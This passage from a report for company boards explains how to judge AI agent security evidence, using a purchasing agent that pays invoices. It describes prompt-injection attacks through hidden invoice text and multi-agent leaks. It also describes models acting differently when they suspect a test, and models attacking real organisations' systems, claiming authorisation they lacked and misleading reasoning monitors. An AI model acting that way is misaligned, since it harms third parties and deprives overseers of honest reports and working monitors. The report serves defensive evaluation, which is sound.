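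Human reviewers can also miss unsafe replies. A scorer that wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies would raise about 90 alarms in 300 attempts, so a clean result means that a reviewer dismissed them all. After 60 false alarms in a row, the reviewer may well dismiss a genuine alarm.

Some tools also record an attempt as a failed attack when they could not judge it, for example because the software crashed or the model's provider blocked the reply. Noumi and colleagues found this when they evaluated the testing tool PyRIT. They expect successful attacks to be over-represented among these cases, since blocked replies are more likely to have been harmful. Suppose 20 of the 300 attempts on the purchasing agent had crashed. If the crashes were unrelated to success, the testers could leave them out, and the bound on the success rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. But if every crash had followed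 a false payment, the success rate would be 20/300, or 6.7%. The test record should therefore list unjudged attempts separately.

Even scorers built on language models can do badly on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Technical University of Munich and others, 2026) compared four such scorers with human judgements of more than 6,000 replies and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. This overstates the problem for an ordinary test, because people judged only replies that another automated scorer had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Two findings should still worry a board. Some attacks looked successful because they generated thousands of replies, one of which a scorer eventually flagged as harmful by mistake. The scorers were also sometimes almost unanimous and wrong, so a company cannot rely on a majority vote among them.

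Testers can correct a rate if they know the scorer's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then divides the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example above, (0.306 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.01, which recovers the true 1%. But the testers have to estimate the two error rates by having people judge a sample of replies, which makes the corrected figure uncertain. With error rates like these and an observed rate of 30%, it takes about 200 human judgements to narrow that figure to a range ten percentage points wide, which is still too wide to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 5%. For rare and expensive failures, it is better to define success so that ordinary software or a bank statement can show whether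 it occurred.

### What makes a result expire

A test result describes the agent on the day of the test, and small changes can make it out of date. The obvious one is a change of model. Suppose the finance department saves money by switching the company's agent from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The provider may also update the model itself, and as a Gulf News commentary points out, the company may have nothing in place to flag the change.

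A model's instructions also affect how safely it behaves. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions, than when developers used the model without them. An employee who shortens the purchasing agent's instructions to save time could remove a sentence that had been stopping attacks.

Giving an agent a new tool can change the result. In the tests that VentureBeat describes, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when writing code but not when operating a graphical interface. If the purchasing agent's owner lets it check suppliers' websites with a web browser, the 300 clean invoices are no evidence of how it will behave there.

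New data sources also give attackers new routes. Suppose the company connects the agent to a shared folder where suppliers upload delivery notes. A fraudster can now hide an instruction in a delivery note, which none of the 300 tests covered. New permissions may increase the loss from each successful attack, even if attacks succeed no more often. If the company raises the agent's limit from £10,000 to £50,000, a £40,000 invoice that a clerk used to check goes straight to payment.

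A company can combine test results from different releases only if it can show that the changes between them did not affect the agent's resistance. Otherwise, if it tests ten releases with 300 clean attempts each, it has 300 attempts on the current release, not 3,000. A company that changes its agent every week may never complete enough tests on one version to support a bound of 0.1%. It would then have to change the agent less often or accept weaker evidence.

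A test result can also become outdated when the company changes nothing, because a new attack technique can raise the success rate against the same agent. To know which results still apply, a company needs at least a list of the models it uses. In the survey behind the Gulf News commentary, only 34% of more than 800 managers in risk, compliance and IT said that their organisation kept a formal list. The commentator's own side commissioned the survey, but he suggests a good question for a board looking at a row of green indicators: "Green as of when, for which version of the process?"

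### Models that recognise a test

A result can also be misleading from the start if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 says it suspects it is being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. This does not prove that it would behave worse in ordinary use.

If a model does behave worse when it sees no sign of a test, a clean result can prove much less. Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 80% of the test invoices as tests and never pays those, while fraudsters' real invoices contain no such clues. Only the other 60 of the 300 attempts are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results will lower the bound. Comparing the agent with a weak reference system does not solve the problem either, because the reference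 may recognise tests less often. Kaur notes that the company will then overestimate how well its testers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

The company can make the clues harder to find. It could arrange for the bank to block payments to the test accounts, then copy real supplier names, amounts and layouts into the test invoices and mix those invoices with ordinary ones in the agent's mailbox. It could also check whether the agent refers genuine invoices to a clerk as often in daily use as it does in the test environment. If it refers 15% of them in the test environment and 3% in daily use, the agent was probably more cautious during the tests than it is in daily use. Similar rates would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent might behave differently in the two settings only when an invoice is hostile.

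## Limits that hold even when the AI is manipulated

A company can assume that a fraudster will succeed in fooling its AI agent, and limit what he gains. It then needs to claim only that a fooled agent can't exceed certain limits, rather than that the agent will never be fooled. To work out what a fooled agent could do, David C suggests supposing that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The board of the company with the purchasing agent can therefore ignore the language model and ask what a thief could do with the agent's login. He could pay out up to £30,000 a day, change suppliers' account numbers, and read and send the company's email.

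### What a payment cap guarantees

The daily cap holds the thief to £30,000 a day only if ordinary software enforces it and the agent cannot alter it. Security engineers have long called such a checkpoint a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists its three requirements: it must check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

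The purchasing agent's cap could fail in several ways. If the agent can also use a company credit card, card payments bypass the check. If the cap is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a fraudster may persuade the agent to ignore it. If the company runs three copies of the agent and the payment software counts each separately, the real cap is £90,000. A tester can look for all these faults by using the agent's login to make a few dozen payment requests just over the limit, rather than sending 60,000 hostile invoices.

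The company can also set the cap closer to what it needs. If its ordinary invoices rarely total more than £12,000 a day, a cap of £15,000 would halve the maximum loss and delay a few payments. It could add a narrower rule that the agent may pay at most £500 to a changed account until the supplier confirms by phone that the money arrived. That rule would have stopped the fraudster's £9,400 invoice, which the daily cap allowed.

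Neither rule limits harm done outside the payment software. A fooled agent could email a supplier's contract terms to a competitor, order £200,000 of unwanted goods, or mark genuine invoices as paid until a supplier stops delivering. The company needs a separate limit for each of these. A monetary limit on orders would work much like the payment cap, but a limit on leaks is harder to set because a single page may contain all the terms that matter. It is safer to give the agent no access to the contracts.

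### Permissions, payees and delays

Removing a permission is usually the cheapest safeguard. The purchasing agent needs to look up orders, but not to read contracts, edit supplier records or email strangers. Each permission the company removes reduces what the thief could do.

Some permissions are dangerous only when combined with untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read such text, the text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. This seems to forbid an agent that reads invoices from paying them, as does the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads.

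The company can avoid the problem by dividing the work. One model reads the invoice and has no tools. It returns only an order number and an amount, and ordinary software checks that both are in the expected format. The software then finds the order, checks that the goods have arrived and that the amount matches, and pays the account on record. A fraudster who manipulates the reading model can make it return the wrong numbers, but he cannot get his own account number into the payment, because the software does not accept one from the invoice. At most, he can make the company pay a real supplier for goods it has received.

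A list of approved payees gives similar protection if the agent cannot edit it. It does not stop a dishonest supplier who is already on the list, or a fraudster who persuades a clerk to change an entry. A list of approved recipients protects data less well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into its report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so checking either fact would not reveal the leak.

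Delay can make an action reversible. If the payment software holds each payment until the next morning, and the finance team compares payments with orders every evening, the team can cancel a false payment before the money leaves. But the company pays its suppliers a day later, and the delay doesn't help if the team misses the fraud. The company could also hold outgoing emails for an hour.

### What the six agencies recommend

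The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2026 supports most of these limits. The agencies advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Several of their recommendations would apply directly to the purchasing agent:

- Give the agent only the privileges its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is complete.
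- Check its permission at every request. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions granted when it started up, and an attacker uses them to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Do not let the agent change its own privileges or write to its own logs.
- Have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
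- Make the agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.
- Start with little autonomy, and reduce it again if something goes wrong.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is harder to apply, because they set no threshold. They tell companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some agents to come close to taking them. The purchasing agent's owner might argue that a cap makes the task low-risk, because the company can afford to lose £30,000. This is a fair argument about money, but suppliers' bank details are sensitive whatever the cap. The guidance also rests on the agencies' judgement. They illustrate it with scenarios and do not measure how much each recommendation reduces losses.

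### A plan that the invoice cannot change

Some designs offer a guarantee about the agent's actions as well as their cost. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It settles the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives, much as a parameterised query settles a database command. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay today's invoices if they match an order:

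1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but no invoices. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the order, and pays the account on record if the details match.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs something from an invoice, it passes the invoice to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software stores the second model's answer without showing it to the planning model. It tags the answer with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
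4. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call. For example, the policy might refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

The fraudster's sentence reaches only the second model. It may make that model return the wrong amount, but it cannot add a step that changes the supplier's bank details, because the plan is already complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, such as paying an invoice or referring it, but cannot create a new branch.

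*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports designs of this kind with a theorem. In its simplified programming language, changing data labelled as untrusted cannot change any value that counts as trusted. This holds for every possible wording of the untrusted data, which an attack success rate cannot establish.

However, the software a company runs may not match the theorem. A programmer may forget a label or write a policy that allows too much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists a machine-checked theorem among the things CaMeL still needed before regulated companies could rely on it. The design also trusts the user's request, so an employee who pastes a supplier's email into that request lets the supplier influence the plan.

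### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than their content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot make the assistant email anyone else, but it can change what the boss reads. A policy can block some misuse of data, but only if someone has anticipated that misuse and written the policy.

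CaMeL's guarantee does not cover bad advice. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its designers explicitly exclude harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL does not protect a clerk who approves a £12,000 invoice because of such a summary. The designers also showed that information can leak through side channels, which are observable behaviours such as whether a program stops with an error.

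The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The database also contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

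The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with separate channels. The researchers had already built an attack that defeats the arrangement in which each agent has its own CaMeL, so a board that saw only the 0.2% might wrongly think that arrangement almost perfect.

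CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that its models processed nearly three times as much text. The reduction may be much larger for less predictable work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and found that CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan became far less useful. Paying invoices against orders is fairly predictable, so it suits CaMeL better than most office work, but an invoice that tells the agent to log in to a supplier's website for the details would be a problem.

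### Simpler designs

CaMeL is one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern deliberately restricts what the agent can do. For the purchasing agent, the patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | How the agent would work | What hostile text could still do |
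|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an employee's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through an invoice, because the model does not read any |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it opens an invoice | Change the details of a listed action, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | Give a false answer about that one invoice |
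| Dual LLM | One model plans, another reads the invoices, and the planner handles the results without seeing them | Change the results |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses, unless a policy refuses them |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a database query | Affect the query, but not how the model words its answer |

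Restricting an AI to a fixed list of tools gives less protection than it seems to if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention an assistant that can use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A hidden instruction could make the assistant use both to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Researchers have tested these designs much less thoroughly than the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have mostly tested these designs against fixed sets of attacks, which is how several of those 12 came to look secure. To help fill this gap, they ran a small test of Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under attack,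 the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it, although it did equally well on banking tasks either way.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers used one small model and one type of adaptive attack, and their employer builds security tools of this kind. A fraudster could also try to weaken Progent's rules, because the language model that writes them may be persuaded to loosen them when it reads new material. A payment cap is safer in this respect, because nothing in an invoice can change it.

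### Guarantees for scoring and image models

For a model that takes in numbers or images, researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to the input will not change the answer. They call this certified robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do it by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking the answer the model gives most often. If the majority is large, a small change by an attacker cannot overturn it. They prove that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

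R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p_B is the share that get the next most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the company replaces its points system for spotting fraud with a trained model that answers "hold" or "pay". It measures amounts in thousands of pounds and the time since the last change of bank details in units of ten days. With σ = 0.5, the model holds 90% of the noisy copies of an invoice. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A fraudster therefore cannot get the invoice paid just by changing the amount by less than £640 or just by waiting less than 6.4 days. If he does both, the guarantee holds as long as the square root of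 the sum of the two squared changes, measured in the model's units, is below 0.64.

The company cannot calculate the 90% exactly, so it has to estimate it from a sample. If the model held all 300 copies in a sample, the company could use the same calculation as for 300 clean invoices to put the true share at 99% or more, and R would rise to about 1.16. The calculation is more reliable here because the company generates the noise itself and the copies are independent. The theorem then extends the result from random changes to the worst change an attacker could choose.

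A patient fraudster can make larger changes. The one who waited from the seventh day to the thirty-first and cut his invoice from £9,400 to £8,500 moved it by √(2.4² + 0.9²) ≈ 2.6, far outside either radius. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer will not change within the radius, so a model that wrongly pays an invoice will still pay it after a small change.

More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guarantee at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a guarantee at radius 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels, which a person might not notice, but far too small to write a legible instruction across a scanned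 invoice.

These guarantees do not extend to the meaning of text. A small numerical distance does not mean a small difference in meaning. "Pay this invoice" and "Do not pay this invoice" differ by two words, while two versions of the same fraudulent request may have no words in common. The fraudster also writes his own document, so there is no honest original to compare it with. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes guarantees for regions of other shapes, but these still cover numerical changes around a given input. A supplier that calls its language model "certified robust" should have to state which changes the certificate covers.

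### Testing the person who approves

Many companies rely on human approval where they have no firm limit, but people often approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent. The agent asked permission before it ran commands, and partway through each session the experimenters put a clearly dangerous command in one of the requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

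The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk who is responsible for the company's money might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. In ordinary use, its customers approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

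What the reviewer sees makes a difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
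| Exact details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from extra information, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one false invoice a year.

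People also turn off approval requests when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the action would do.

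The company that owns the purchasing agent can measure its clerk's reliability by planting false requests, as Anthropic did. Suppose it mixes 40 of them with 800 genuine requests over three months and sets the payment software to block any false ones she approves. If she approves six, her miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. If she refuses all 40, the upper bound is still about 7%. The company should also record how many genuine requests she refuses.

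The planted requests should include notes that the agent wrote after reading a hostile invoice, because the clerk would see such notes in a real fraud. Some requests should arrive late on a busy day. The clerk should know that the company runs such tests, but not when, and the requests should be rare enough that she does not start looking for them.

The result can change how the board interprets other tests. In the test with 300 hostile invoices, the purchasing agent referred 83 to a clerk. If she approved 15% of those, the company would make about 12 false payments, and their combined attack success rate would be about 4% instead of zero.

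Human approval also does not limit the size of the loss, because the agent's £30,000 cap does not apply to invoices that a person approves. The payment software could require two approvals for payments above £50,000 and refuse any above £250,000. If each approver independently missed 15% of false invoices, about 2% would get past both. But if both rely on the same note from the agent, they will probably make the same mistakes, so the second approver should phone the supplier without reading the note.

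## What logs can prove after deployment

A log is a record that software makes automatically as it works. Unlike tests run beforehand, logs show what the purchasing agent has done since the company began relying on it. If somebody disputes a payment, the company can work out what happened from its logs, provided it has kept the right ones.

### Reconstructing a disputed payment

Suppose a supplier phones on 14 September to ask why nobody has paid its August invoice for £12,600. The company's bank statement shows that it paid £12,600 on 21 August, but into an account the supplier has never used. The agent prepared the payment and a clerk approved it. An investigator collects seven records:

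| Record | What it shows here | Question nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent read, and its source | An invoice from an email address one letter different from the supplier's, with a sentence in white text giving a "corrected" account number | Did somebody manipulate the agent, or did it make a mistake? |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Release 3.4, including the instruction to refer any change of bank details to a clerk | Do the earlier test results apply to this agent, or had somebody changed it? |
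| Model's output | A note to the clerk: "Account number matches invoice" | Did the model write the misleading note, or did other software garble it? |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | The agent changed the supplier's account number at 10:14 and prepared the payment at 10:15 | What else did the agent do, for example to other suppliers' records? |
| Permission checks | The supplier database allowed the change, and the payment software held the payment for approval | Did the safeguards follow their rules, or did something bypass them? |
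| Approver, and what that person saw | The clerk approved at 16:52; her screen showed the note but not the old account number | Did she ignore a warning, or never receive one? |
| Final action | The bank's reference, the time and the receiving account | When did the money leave, and where should the bank look for it? |

The records show that a fraudster manipulated the agent and that the agent did not follow its instruction to refer changes of bank details. The database and the payment software followed their rules, but the rules were poor. The agent could still edit supplier records, and the clerk could not see that an account number had changed. The company can correct both. It might have blamed the clerk if it had not kept a copy of her screen.

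The company needs to keep both the invoice file and the text its software extracted from it, because anyone who reopens the invoice will not see the white sentence. It also has to keep the model's output, since running the same prompt again may produce a different answer.

These records come from several systems, and an investigator can connect them only if they share a reference number and the systems' clocks are synchronized. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents work together to approve payments and one payment is wrong. Each agent did a small part of the job and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend a single audit log that covers every exchange between agents.

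### Three uses for the same records

Staff or software must examine the records within minutes to detect an attack in progress. David C points out that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. Suppose the supplier database refuses six account number changes in one afternoon, each after the agent has read an email from the same address. Staff could block that address before a seventh attempt.

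An investigation can take weeks, so complete records matter more than speed. An investigator missing just one of the seven records may be unable to determine who was at fault.

Logs can also show over time whether safeguards work. If the agent made 4,000 payments last quarter, the company can check every one against the limits and approvals. If every payment above £10,000 has an approval, the rule held in every case, which is stronger evidence than a sample would provide. But if the agent never tried to exceed its £30,000 daily limit, the log cannot show whether the payment software would have enforced it. The company should therefore count the requests each safeguard refused as well as the payments it allowed.

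### What an absence of alarms means

Management may tell the board that monitoring raised no alarms all year. Suppose fraudsters fooled the agent five times that year. Monitoring with a 10% chance of detecting each attack would miss all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), while monitoring with a 90% chance would do so about once in 100,000 times. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence unless the board knows how likely the monitoring is to detect an attack.

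The company can find out by planting attacks. A tester can use the agent's login to make the tool calls that a fooled agent would make, sending the money to an account the company controls. Hostile invoices are a poor test, because the agent will resist most of them and leave nothing to detect. The staff who respond to alarms should not know when to expect the planted attacks, as with the false requests planted for the clerk.

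Suppose the company plants 40 attacks over three months, and its payment software holds every payment until the next morning. The board could ask for four measures:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Attacks that a person recognised, out of all those planted | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Time to detection | From the first harmful tool call until a person recognises the attack | Within an hour for 22, a day for another 9 and three days for another 3; never for 6 |
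| Time to stop | From detection until the agent can no longer act | Median 20 minutes, longest 15 hours |
| Share reversed | Attacks whose payment the company cancelled before the money left, out of all those planted | 27 of 40 (68%) |

Forty attacks give only a rough estimate of the share detected, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 94%. If management divided the 27 reversed payments by the 34 detected attacks instead of all 40, it could report 79% rather than 68%. An average detection time would likewise leave out the six attacks that nobody detected, which are the worst cases. The company should not count money it recalled from the test account, because a real fraudster would probably have emptied the account.

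The longest detection and shutdown times determine how much the company could lose. An attack that ran for three days before anyone noticed, and for another 15 hours before anyone switched the agent off, could use up four daily allowances, or £120,000. The company should also report false alarms, because a monitor could detect every attack simply by flagging every payment. Flagging even 2% of 4,000 genuine payments each quarter would give staff 80 false alarms to dismiss.

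### Anthropic's review of its own records

Anthropic had very detailed records of a failure that nobody noticed for months. The company tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of such tests. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No outsider steered the models, so the incidents are evidence about the value of records, not about manipulation.

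Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic could reconstruct the attacks in detail from the records. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

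The records did not prevent any of this. The attacks began in April, and nobody found them for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves.

Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. If attacks are rare, a company that has an employee read a few of its agent's logs each month would probably also miss them.

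A search of the records can also miss incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. It had used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, but the agent missed some. Staff found the missed runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still have about a 24% chance of finding all four (0.7⁴), and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

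### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can log this text. The log proves that the model wrote the reasoning, but not that the reasoning is why it acted as it did.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems largely because they believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. In its later assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on the models' own statements.

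Its researchers had tested those statements against the model's behaviour. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information that the original had received during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but the original had clearly said so about only 1% of them in its written reasoning. The researchers also replayed the attack from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the attack about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, the new evidence should have made it attack less. It did abandon the plan to publish the package when the researchers told it unambiguously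 that the target was live on the public internet.

Questioning a model afterwards is no more reliable. Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to attack its target. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had no such permission. The investigator of the £12,600 payment could probably get several explanations from the purchasing agent by changing the question.

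She could learn more from an experiment like Anthropic's replays. Using a copy of the agent, she could process the fraudster's invoice 50 times as it arrived and 50 times with the white sentence removed. If the agent changes the account number 18 times with the sentence and never without it, the sentence almost certainly causes the change. She can run this experiment only if the company kept the invoice and the agent's instructions, and the developer still offers the same version of the model.

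Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic replayed the incidents to several of its new monitors, those that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because they treated as true its claim that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. An alarm for the purchasing agent should therefore depend on what the agent does, such as changing an account number, and not on its stated reason.

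### Records that look legitimate

A log can be complete and accurate without revealing an attack. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses a trusted agent through a compromised tool. The company had checked the agent's permissions only at installation, and other agents had come to trust whatever it did. Every log entry is true because the agent took the action and had permission to do so. An auditor who checks only whether an authorised user took each action will find nothing wrong. The agencies add that detection software usually looks for unusual behaviour, so it may miss an attacker who acts under a trusted agent's identity.

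The company could make such an attack easier to spot by recording where each action began. The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. An investigator could then see that the purchasing agent changed an account number just after it read an email from an unknown address. These logs would not help against an attacker who controls the tool that supplies the information, and who could also falsify what the tool reports.

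The company therefore also needs evidence from outside the agent's records, and it should choose evidence that can expose the type of fraud in question. A monthly statement from the supplier would expose the £12,600 fraud by showing the invoice as unpaid, as long as the company gets the statement from a known contact and someone other than the agent checks it. Comparing payments with deliveries would not expose this fraud, because the supplier had delivered the goods.

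### Altered and missing records

The six agencies' update agent, which deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to, shows why an agent should not control the evidence of its own actions. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. For the purchasing agent, the email, database and payment software would each write their own records to a separate store that the agent's login cannot reach.

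Administrators may still be able to alter that store, but a hash chain makes their changes visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a record, and changing even one digit in the record produces a completely different code. In a chain, each record also contains the previous record's hash. If a dishonest administrator edits record 500 of 10,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. He could recalculate the hashes in the 9,500 later records in a moment, so someone he cannot influence must hold a copy of a recent hash. If the company sends its latest hash to its auditor every evening, he can secretly alter only records made since it last sent one.

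The VeritasChain Standards Organization publishes a free framework for such logs, which combines hash chains with digital signatures and public records that anyone can add to but nobody can edit. Its founder argues that people affected by an AI system's decision need "mathematical proof" instead of logs they have to trust. That proof shows only that nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it, so if the fraudster's invoice gave a false delivery date, the log will preserve the false date.

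A chain also cannot reveal an event the software never recorded. The company can look for such gaps by comparing totals. If the bank statement shows 412 payments in a month and the agent's log shows 411, someone should find the missing entry.

### Privacy and retention

The records of the £12,600 payment include the supplier's bank details, the clerk's name and when she was working. A full set of these logs would be valuable to a thief, and the company may have no right to keep all of it indefinitely. But if the company had deleted the agent's inputs and outputs after two weeks, it would have had nothing to investigate when the supplier phoned 24 days after the payment. The agencies also warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with much repetition.

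The company might keep tool calls, permission checks and approvals for as long as its accounting records, but delete invoice text and model output after a year. It should suspend deletion of the records for any disputed payment. It can also encrypt personal details under separate keys, then later destroy a key to make those details unreadable without breaking the hash chain. VeritasChain claims that this method is compatible with European data protection law.

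### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products and systems used for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit. Paying a company's suppliers is not a listed purpose, so the requirement probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent, although it might cover the same company's recruitment software.

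VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, explains that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their operation. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and allow both its provider and the organisation using it to monitor how it works. Under Articles 19 and 26, both must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. A company whose suppliers might complain after six months has reason to keep its logs longer.

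The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review described the amending law in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

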